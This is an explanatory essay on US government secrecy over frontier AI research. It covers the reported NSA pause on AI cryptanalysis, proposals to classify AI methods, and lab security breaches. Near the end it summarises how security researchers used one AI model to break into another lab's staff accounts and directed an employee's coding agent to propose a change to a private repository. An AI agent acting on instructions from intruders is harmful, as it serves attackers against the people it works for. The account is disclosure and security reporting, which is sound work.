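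Private cryptography researchers also had different motives from frontier AI labs. Davida, Bernstein and Junger were academics who wanted to publish, and they were willing to complain to Congress or go to court. Frontier labs keep most of their best methods secret anyway, and they have government contracts and product launches to protect. A lab that receives a quiet request to withhold a paper may be happy to agree. The constitutional questions left over from the 1990s could therefore remain open for a long time, because a court can settle them only if someone is willing to sue.

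Finally, the NSA had a more specific reason to fear cryptography papers than it has to fear most AI papers. A good published cipher could stop the agency from reading a foreign government's messages, possibly for decades. Most AI training methods threaten no particular intelligence operation, and better ones may replace them within a year or two. The government would therefore have had an easier time showing a court that publication would cause real harm for some of the cryptography it failed to suppress than it would for most AI research.

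## Is AI research on breaking encryption becoming the first exception?

Research on breaking encryption is the only AI research that the government has reportedly asked private labs to stop. No official order is public and the NSA disputes the reports, so most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources and a few carefully worded company statements.

Internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the most common systems, is safe only while nobody can quickly split a very large number into the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make it. A weakness in such a system is a shortcut that makes its problem easier to solve. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer would offer a shortcut for RSA and for elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common family. The National Institute of Standards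 and Technology (NIST) has therefore approved replacements based on different problems, called post-quantum cryptography, but a large organization can take years to switch to them.

### Three labs slow down

VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

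Reuters gave the fullest account of the pause on 6 December, in a report that Geo News also published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's nearly stopped in November.

The date for OpenAI is less certain. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had recently held back from possible breakthroughs in cryptography, and three days later the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. Later summaries confused some of the details. *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research* (Oreskovic, 2026) gave OpenAI the October date that Reuters had given Anthropic.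 *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) placed the order to stop in the week of the NSA's public warning, which is inconsistent with its statement that Anthropic stopped in October.

The more important disagreement is about whether every lab complied. VandeHei wrote that this was unclear, while Reuters' sources said all three had paused. Both could be right if "pause" meant less than a full stop. According to the Times' sources, as reported in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small, dedicated team that worked closely with the agency. If a lab kept such a team going, its employees could truthfully give reporters different answers about whether it had paused.

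Anthropic published other work on cryptography during the pause. On 30 November, when its research had supposedly been on hold for a month or more, the company announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer standards meant to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that outside experts considered the attack impractical. Perhaps Anthropic had finished the research before October, or perhaps the NSA cared less about it. Faisal relayed a Financial Times report that the labs' unpublished findings, rather than these papers, prompted the warning that came two days after the announcement.

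### A warning without the details

On 2 December the NSA told the owners and operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. Eight large technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the call to switch.

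That same day the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages were compatible, since a weakness can be serious before anyone can exploit it. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that researchers expected the attacks to improve. But the combination alarmed people, partly because nobody would say what the weakness was. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed but couldn't give all the details yet. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed, and bitcoin lost more than a fifth of its value.

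Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI tried to calm concerns with a joint statement on Saturday 5 December. They said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

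The companies also said they had promptly reported the findings to the government, consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. To a cryptographer at a university, this looks much like classification, because she can't read the work and doesn't know who can. But as far as anyone knows, the companies could publish the findings without breaking a secrecy law.

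The joint statement neither confirmed nor denied a pause. Barrett reported that on 8 December the NSA began disputing reports that it had asked for one. The NSA's position is hard to reconcile with the accounts in the Times, Axios and Reuters, although all of these rely on unnamed people. The dispute may partly be about wording. If the agency urged a lab to be careful and the lab then stopped work, the two might describe the same conversation differently.

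### The rules the NSA is considering

According to the Reuters report in Geo News, the NSA has shown AI companies a set of proposed rules that would go further than a pause. They include:

- government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- a first look for the NSA at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking
- limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI

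#### Clearances

This proposal would require a researcher to get a clearance before anyone had discovered anything to classify. In that respect it resembles the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons more than ordinary classification. But a clearance only determines who may do the work, so a cleared researcher who found a new weakness could still publish it unless the rules also made the finding secret or she had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

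One of Reuters' sources evidently expects the findings to become secret too. The source said some non-American cryptographers might be forbidden to look at their own work because it had been classified. Officials would find it difficult to classify research that a lab had done independently, but they could classify the results of a small team working for the NSA under contract, or the NSA's own analysis of what the labs had already found. The arrangement that the Times described could therefore lead to real classification without any new law, though nobody has reported such a contract.

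#### A first look

The labs already tell the government about major findings, so this rule would mostly make an existing practice mandatory. It resembles the voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s. How strict it would be depends on what the NSA could do after its review. A lab could publish the next day if the agency could only comment, but a power to refuse permission would make the rule a prior restraint and, in effect, a form of classification.

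The NSA's first look also poses a problem that a review by most other agencies would not. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and a weakness that nobody else knows about is useful to its code-breakers until the owners of the affected systems fix it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert quoted by Wheatley, said that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In this case the agency publicly urged everyone to switch, and did so sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. That is some evidence that its defenders prevailed this time, but it doesn't show what the agency would do about a weakness that mainly affected foreign systems.

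#### Limits on commercial users

The third rule would restrict what a product does for its customers, like the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to make a pathogen. It would not make anything secret. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Its effects could still spread well beyond the labs. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) reported that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research, leaving the work to the NSA and researchers it approved. A professor could continue by hand or with a downloaded model, but she might take years longer than an approved colleague.

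How much useful research this would block depends on which cryptography it covers. Live Science's *AI found a weakness* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview supplied a missing insight in an attack on HAWK, a proposed cryptographic scheme. Combined with known techniques, the insight substantially reduced HAWK's estimated security margin. Cryptographers want to find such problems before anyone depends on a scheme. A rule covering all cryptographic algorithms would stop this work, though one limited to "widely used cryptography", the phrase in the joint statement, might allow it.

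#### What nobody outside knows

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends these proposals as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. Democracy Now! said the NSA had already "directed" the companies to limit their research, but found the agency's legal authority unclear.

The obvious sources of authority all have gaps. The part of Trump's executive order that covers model testing doesn't authorize mandatory permits. The Commerce Department could use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June, to keep findings from foreign staff. But those controls would give it little basis for requiring an American to have a clearance, because explaining a finding to an American in California isn't an export. The simplest method would be for labs to sign contracts with the NSA, but this wouldn't bind a startup or university that refused to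 sign.

### Should the government decide?

Sam Altman thinks it is. On a 6 December podcast, he called research into code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government had correctly decided that it gets to settle "who sees what when". He described encryption as a bit of a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong.

Altman doesn't endorse everything the government asks for; he complained in June when it delayed GPT-5.6. But his view is convenient for a company that needs the government's goodwill to launch products. It also differs from the joint statement OpenAI had signed with Anthropic the day before, which cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two positions are consistent if Altman believes that the government has the right to make this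 decision but might make it badly.

VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials have a more specific worry, that China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. This is a good reason to guard what the labs have already found. A mathematical shortcut may take only a few pages to write down, and a government that has stored years of intercepted messages could use it to read them even after everyone had switched to new standards. The worry is a weaker reason to stop the research, because although spies would have nothing new to steal, the labs couldn't warn anyone about the next weakness. Better security at the labs, if it worked, would address the same fear without giving up those warnings.

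Soghoian objects that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Two American labs independently found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that others could too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Some estimates put China only about 90 days behind in the race.

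This objection is decisive against keeping the weaknesses secret forever, but less convincing against keeping them secret until most important systems have switched. Even a few months' delay would let some banks, hospitals and agencies finish switching. But outsiders can't tell which plan the NSA has, because it has published no end date.

Daniel Castro's *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, 2026) makes a broader case for openness, arguing that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave Americans and their government more exposed. It cites two episodes. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which the government would hold spare keys, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had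 secretly influenced a NIST standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, to undermine its security. NIST later withdrew the standard.

These are strong examples of why outsiders need to check the government's own cryptography, but they are less relevant to a weakness in a system that the whole world already uses. Castro favors responsible disclosure, in which a researcher privately tells whoever can fix a flaw and publishes after they have fixed it. With an ordinary software bug, this may take weeks or months. With RSA, the fix could require millions of organizations to replace their encryption, so responsible disclosure might also keep the details hidden for years. A vital difference from the NSA's approach is that Castro's would still let researchers keep searching in the meantime.

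The clearance proposal would be especially hard on foreign researchers. American AI companies employ experts from many countries, and Reuters noted that the firms would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve key research for American staff. A foreign researcher who had spent a year on a problem could lose access to her own notes. She would still remember the main idea but have less reason to stay in the United States, so a rule intended to keep this knowledge from foreign governments could lead some of the people who have it to move abroad.

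Industry opposition was growing by 7 December, when *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that major companies and independent experts were warning that research controls would hurt national security. The next day, Soghoian told Democracy Now! that the switch shouldn't have happened "in this rushed manner" and that the government should give much clearer information.

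### Why encryption may be different

Encryption falls within the mission of the NSA, which has existed since 1952. Its mathematicians can judge a claimed weakness, and VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency able to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. No agency has comparable expertise in training better models. If a lab reported a cheaper training method, officials might not know whether it mattered, let alone which parts to protect.

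The possible harm is also unusually specific. Officials can name the systems at risk and explain what an attacker would do with a shortcut, so they could easily meet the classification order's requirement to describe the damage that disclosure might cause. In court, though, someone defending a researcher's right to publish would surely quote the government's own statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, because the usual test for a prior restraint requires immediate harm. The government could answer that the threat isn't immediate precisely because the details are still secret.

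Once people have replaced RSA, there is also little reason to keep a weakness in it secret, because the weakness then matters mainly for old messages that someone has stored. A general training method may become obsolete too, but nobody can tell the lab in advance when publishing it will be safe.

Finally, researchers can usually recognize this kind of work. Someone who asks a model to attack RSA knows she is trying to break encryption, whereas someone trying to make training cheaper may not know which abilities the resulting model will have. But some cases are unclear. In late November there were rumors that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. This is a question in pure mathematics, but some answers to it would have major consequences for encryption. A clearance rule for "sensitive" cryptography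 could therefore affect mathematicians who don't think of themselves as code-breakers.

### Signs that the exception is spreading

The clearest sign would be a similar request about another subject. If the government asked labs to pause research on finding software flaws or designing proteins, it would be applying the same approach in fields where the NSA has less expertise or none. A request to withhold a general training method would be more significant, because it would concern how to build frontier models rather than one of their capabilities.

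So far the public record contains reported requests and draft rules. A binding Commerce Department rule, a new classification order without the ownership condition, or a law passed by Congress would also matter, because the government could later use it on other research. Restrictions written into contracts would be harder to spot. Outsiders might notice them only through advertisements for jobs that require clearances, or through foreign researchers leaving teams that don't work on encryption.

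DiMolfetta reported in August that the NSA wants access to "all the models", but this is a less reliable sign, because an agency can test every model without restricting any research. A stronger sign would be if the proposed first look at code-breaking findings expanded to cover everything a lab discovers.

The pause could also end. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems by mid-2027, although much of the world will take longer. If the labs resume the research and publish the weaknesses once the most important systems are safe, the pause will look like a long responsible disclosure. Encryption will have become a lasting exception if the researchers still need the NSA's permission once those systems are safe.

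## Who has proposed secrecy for frontier AI research, and what would it cover?

The NSA's draft rules on code-breaking would cover a small part of AI research. Some people outside the government have proposed covering much more, and the broadest plan would make the methods for building powerful models state secrets. Most of the other proposals would protect research from theft or regulate finished models, and would still let researchers publish their own training methods.

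### "Lock Down the Labs"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known call for secrecy. He had criticized the company's security in an internal memo, and OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays with a chapter titled "Lock Down the Labs". He argued that within a few years American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, and that China would steal it.

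Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both weights and algorithmic secrets, but he thought the secrets were more urgent. A thief would gain little from GPT-4's weights, but the labs were already inventing the methods that would produce much stronger models. He estimated that American labs' unpublished methods could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. Thousands of people had access to the most important methods, with almost no background checks. He thought only dozens of people at a given lab needed to know the details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them closely.

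Under his plan, a frontier lab would look much like a weapons program:

- Researchers would hold security clearances, work in rooms built for handling secret intelligence, and have less freedom to leave.
- Data centers would have no connection to outside networks and would have guards like those at a secure military base.
- The NSA or a similar agency would constantly try to break in.

He doubted that companies could do this alone. A security expert had told him that China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash program, and that cutting the odds of theft below ten percent would take, "more or less, a government project".

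This would be close to classification in practice. Aschenbrenner listed threatening leakers with prison among the things only a government can do, but he named no law that would let officials do so when the secret belonged to a private company. He also did not say exactly what should trigger these measures. He expected the government to demand a crackdown eventually, perhaps only when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was close, and he wanted the labs to start before then.

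His main historical example is a decision that scientists made without the government. In 1940, colleagues persuaded the reluctant physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material useful in reactors. No official had classified the results, so the episode supports voluntary restraint by scientists at least as well as it supports a government lockdown.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

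In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. To speed up the work, it asked Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the Pentagon give AI supplies its highest priority rating. It didn't ask for the research to be classified, although the original Manhattan Project was secret. Officials could still have classified the research done under those contracts, since they can classify work that a company does for the government.

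*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is an attempt to work out how a national project would operate. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at leading labs. Their main conclusion was that the United States had no real lead over China, because China could take whatever the labs discovered.

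They proposed a partnership in which the labs would do the research and the Energy Department would probably supervise. Most of the officials and specialists they consulted thought the government would be bad at running such a project day to day. Investors would keep paying for most of the project and earn returns from any models it could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the models.

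The research would move to new sites far from cities, where spies would find it harder to eavesdrop. Harris and Harris considered the government's ordinary clearance process slow and incomplete, and wanted to vet staff more thoroughly. Private firms could run the checks, and the president could probably issue an executive order that recognized the results and let labs hire and fire based on them. A senior researcher at one lab told them that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, so they also wanted to expand a program that lets national laboratories employ foreigners.

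The project Harris and Harris proposed would closely guard weights, training methods and major decisions. Everyone they consulted agreed that its existence couldn't be hidden, because China would notice a project that used so much energy. They also wanted strong protection for whistleblowers and a public commitment to democratic oversight, which would be hard to combine with complete secrecy.

Their plan relies more on vetting and physical security than on any new class of secret information. Letting investors fund the project would make classification harder, because it would weaken the government's claim to own the discoveries. But the public version has many redacted passages, including one about the legal tools for dealing with researchers who fail the vetting, so the full version may include more classification.

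The two men didn't name an event that should start the project. They expected the government to recognize the need suddenly, when it would be too late to build secure data centers, so they wanted construction to begin early, even without a decision to launch a national project.

#### An objection from people who share the premise

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also treated advanced AI as a matter of national security, but they opposed a Manhattan Project for it. They argued that China would see a giant American facility as a bid for permanent dominance and would try to sabotage it. They expected the great powers to deter one another by threatening to disable any AI project that got too far ahead, an arrangement they called mutual assured AI malfunction.

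They still wanted tight control over advanced chips and the weights of the most dangerous models, largely to keep them from terrorists. Research on training methods could remain open under those controls. This kind of deterrence may even require some openness, because each country has to be able to see how far the other has progressed.

Harris and Harris discussed the idea with Hendrycks but drew a different conclusion. They thought China was just as likely to sabotage private labs as a national project, so avoiding a national project would gain the United States nothing. This seems too confident. A company that sells chatbots around the world, including in many of China's trading partners, looks less like a weapons program than a guarded government site in the desert does. But the difference would shrink if the company openly said it was about to build superintelligence.

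### Making training methods state secrets

The clearest proposal to classify frontier research comes from a critic of government secrecy. Jason Ross Arnold is a political scientist who has written a book about the failures of American open-government laws. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, argued that the labs had become strategic sites and that the government should stop treating them as ordinary companies. He proposed three levels of control:

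- Low-risk models would face almost no rules beyond minimal public disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish more and undergo safety evaluations, but the state would enforce secrecy for particularly sensitive assets, such as weights and new algorithms.
- High-risk models would require cleared staff, secure data centers that the government audits, and a new classification system covering both the models and the methods for building them.

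The cheap training method from the earlier example is a new algorithm, so it could become secret at the intermediate level. At the high-risk level it would be a state secret. The lab would still have the method but would no longer control who could learn it.

A model's level would depend on how well it plans, how independently it makes decisions, whether it keeps its goals when someone tries to interfere with them, and whether it has military uses. A White House task force of lab executives, independent scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between levels. These criteria describe finished models, so they would often apply too late to keep a method secret. The thresholds that a born-secret law for AI might use would have the same problem.

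Arnold didn't explain what legal authority the new system would use. Covering research that companies pay for themselves would probably require an act of Congress. The bill he endorsed, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, is far milder than his plan. It would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a "playbook" on the weaknesses of advanced AI systems, how to detect threats to them, and what to do in an emergency. Arnold called the bill a first step, but it would offer companies advice without classifying their research.

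### The bills and plans of 2026

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The more prominent proposals that year mostly called for companies to disclose more.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, is typical. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes another bipartisan bill from July, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland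 Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This power would apply to products, not research.

One bill from October does address theft. It would have NIST help companies stop foreign rivals from training models on the answers of American ones, according to Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. A sponsor argued that such copying rewards stealing over innovation. Aschenbrenner had a similar worry, but the bill would respond with guidance and industry meetings.

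Groups outside Congress have offered their own drafts:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.
- Anthropic has proposed a law that would require testing, public reports of the findings, independent evaluation and a strong security program, as New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reported.
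- Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill by Hamza Chaudhry from 4 December, would require independent testing before anyone uses a powerful system and would ban the most dangerous systems.

The first of these comes closest to the research itself, but it wouldn't keep anything secret. Officials would only learn something about how labs make their models. The ban in the third is harsher than classification in one respect, because the government could classify a dangerous system and still let a lab build it.

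#### Nuclear safety without nuclear secrecy

In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposed treating AI the way the United States treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. The framework borrows from safety rules for nuclear plants rather than from secrecy rules.

Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear sites and on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, much as federal inspectors do at nuclear plants and large banks. Companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences.

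Because the levels would be published, every developer would know which safeguards each level of danger requires, whereas the threshold in Trump's executive order is classified. Resident examiners would see a great deal of confidential research and would presumably have to protect it, but the framework is meant to check the safeguards.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. They have certainly led people to very different policies: a crash program like the Manhattan Project, secrecy from the moment of creation as under the Atomic Energy Act, or inspectors like those at nuclear power plants. A politician who compares AI with nuclear technology could have any of these in mind.

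AI executives also sent Washington competing plans for superintelligence in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). They disagreed over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Containing a model might mean only restricting who can use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

### Did Biden officials threaten to classify mathematics?

The most widely repeated story about AI secrecy comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In March 2024 he compared AGI with the atomic bomb and called OpenAI the "security equivalent of swiss cheese" (Hetzner 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*). Aschenbrenner and Arnold both quoted the phrase to argue for much stricter secrecy. But when Andreessen met Biden officials that May, he was horrified by what he heard about government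 control.

#### What Andreessen said, and how it changed

In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner, Ben Horowitz, recorded a podcast about why they were endorsing Trump, which Fortune reported on at the time. They said they had told officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its uses, might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. According to Andreessen, the officials replied that the government had made whole areas of physics state secrets in the nuclear era and would do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". He called this "verbatim" and said he couldn't tolerate the idea that linear algebra, which undergraduates learn and AI relies on, might become a state secret.

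Later versions changed the emphasis:

- On Joe Rogan's podcast in November 2024, Andreessen talked about companies. In the passage that Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quoted, officials tell him that startups have no chance and that the government will control the two or three firms that remain.
- In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss both stories. The threat to mathematics was now conditional: officials would restrict the math behind AI if they decided they needed to.
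- In February 2026 Horowitz told the story as his own exchange with a single official. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he recalled saying that regulating models amounts to outlawing math. The official answered, "Yes, we can do that", and mentioned nuclear physics in the 1940s.
- In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote "True" above a clip of Andreessen's December interview. The account by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, is about the government controlling a few big companies and doesn't mention secret mathematics.

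The exchange was first described as a threat, but Horowitz later described it as a claim about what the government is able to do. Horowitz was speaking almost two years after the meeting, so he may have forgotten some of the details. Andreessen gave his first account within about two months, but he was giving reasons to vote for Trump. He later donated at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. The outlet also disclosed that he and his wife had invested in it.

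The accounts agree that an official cited the secrecy around nuclear physics as a precedent, and the official probably did. But the official seems to have been responding to an investor who argued that nobody can regulate math. "Yes, we can" is a natural reply to that argument and doesn't imply that anyone has a plan to do it. The reply also overstated the law, since the Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover entire branches of physics and there is no equivalent law for mathematics.

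#### The replies

Nobody has publicly identified the official. On the July podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen mentioned meeting Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, his commerce secretary. They didn't connect any of the three with the remark in the passage quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*.

When Weiss asked Sam Altman about a plan to protect a few favored companies, he replied, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." He said OpenAI had been in a room with officials and other companies, but nobody had proposed anything like that. He also doubted that the Biden administration was competent enough to do it. Altman had a reason to deny the story, because OpenAI would have been one of the favored companies. The part of his answer that Fox Business reported in *ChatGPT CEO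 talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* is also about competition, so it neither confirms nor denies the threat to mathematics.

Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, gave an indirect answer in 2025. When Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, told him that the administration had done very little to hold AI back and brought up Andreessen's criticism, Buchanan called for "intellectual humility" and said officials should understand what they are doing before they act. It would be odd for an administration with that attitude to plan to classify whole fields of mathematics, but Buchanan may not have known what every colleague told investors.

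#### Is there a document?

No public document supports the claim that the Biden administration planned to classify the mathematics behind AI. Neither Biden's executive order on AI nor his later export rule restricted research. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) also treated the alleged plans as going well beyond the administration's public measures. In July 2024, two weeks after the podcast, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government not to restrict the release of model weights yet. Letting companies publish entire models would have made little sense if the government was preparing to classify the mathematics behind them.

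The Trump administration has controlled the White House since January 2025 but has not released a written plan to classify mathematics, which also suggests that there wasn't one. Sacks publicly endorsed Andreessen's story, and officials would have had strong political reasons to release such a plan if they had found it. The plan could have been in classified files or existed only in conversation, but a serious program to restrict a whole science would have involved many agencies and left more evidence than two investors' memories.

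### How far the proposals got

The table compares the main plans. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are missing because they argued against a national project.

| Plan | What it would keep secret | Who would hold the secrets | Authority | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Weights and algorithmic secrets | Labs under government-grade security | None named | None set, but labs should start at once |
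| The commission's Manhattan Project | Nothing specified | Contractors | New funding from Congress | None needed |
| Harris and Harris | Weights, methods and major decisions | Labs, with the Energy Department supervising | Executive order for vetting, Congress for money | A decision to launch the project |
| Arnold | Weights and new algorithms; at high risk, all methods | Labs with cleared staff | A new classification system | The model's risk level |
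| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Nothing specified | Companies, with examiners inside | New federal standards | The model's hazard level |

None of these plans has led to a public law or order that classifies private AI research. In November 2025, Trump compared the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the program is meant to use AI for scientific research, and it leaves the frontier labs privately owned.

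Aschenbrenner's list may have had more influence than the other plans, and the government has at least moved in the direction he wanted. Much of the security help that Trump's NSPM-11 offers companies is help Aschenbrenner asked for in 2024. But the offer is voluntary, and Aschenbrenner thought voluntary measures would fail because each lab would fear falling behind the others.

The NSA is reportedly considering clearances for code-breaking research, which would go further, at least on that subject. The idea emerged after labs found specific weaknesses in the internet's encryption, whereas Aschenbrenner and Arnold had asked the government to act on a forecast.

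## Would classification keep the research from rivals, and at what cost?

Frontier labs already hide much of what a rival would want to steal. They leave their best training methods out of their papers, and for months at a time they keep models stronger than any they sell. AI Frontiers expects them to release even less as models get better at AI research, because a company has little reason to sell its competitors the tool that speeds up its own work. Classification would therefore help only if it stopped leaks that the companies' own secrecy doesn't.

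### How well the labs guard their secrets

The usual scale for AI security comes from the research organization RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defined five levels by the strongest attacker that a lab could probably keep out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of 20 experts to extend the scale to training methods and other know-how.

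| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in their routine work | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
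| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Level 2 is mostly ordinary good practice. At level 3, a lab labels and tracks sensitive documents, watches for insiders, and bans personal devices from research. From level 4 upward, the lab starts to resemble an intelligence agency.

Companies seldom disclose which security level they meet. Google wrote in the documentation for Gemini 2.5, a model from 2025, that it had "been aligned with RAND SL2", meaning level 2. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart said that researchers at some labs still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected the practice to decline. Level 2 requires weights to stay on servers, so a lab that allows this does not meet even that level.

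Outsiders have got into several labs:

- In 2023 a hacker with no known government ties entered OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models.
- In July 2025 a staff member of the federal Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.
- In April 2026 a few members of a private online chat reportedly got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.
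- In an operation that began in July 2026, three researchers took over the accounts of OpenAI employees.

The last of these came closest to OpenAI's research. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that the three hackers worked for Hacktron, a small security firm in India. They used Anthropic's Claude to exploit a flaw in OpenAI's help forum and moved from there into employees' accounts. To prove what they could reach, they told one employee's coding agent to propose a harmless change to the private repository that holds the core code for OpenAI's systems. They stopped without reading the code and told OpenAI, which paid them $6,500, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026).

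On RAND's scale, three people with a chatbot are far closer to levels 2 and 3 than to a state operation. The scale measures attackers in people and money, and AI now lets a small team do more, so a lab may be less safe than its level suggests. None of these breaches shows what China has taken. An intelligence agency that copied a lab's methods would try to hide the theft, and the lab might never find out.

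### What classification would add to trade secrecy

The United States can prosecute theft of AI technology under trade-secret law, as it did with Linwei Ding, a former software engineer at Google. Ding copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and data center software to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

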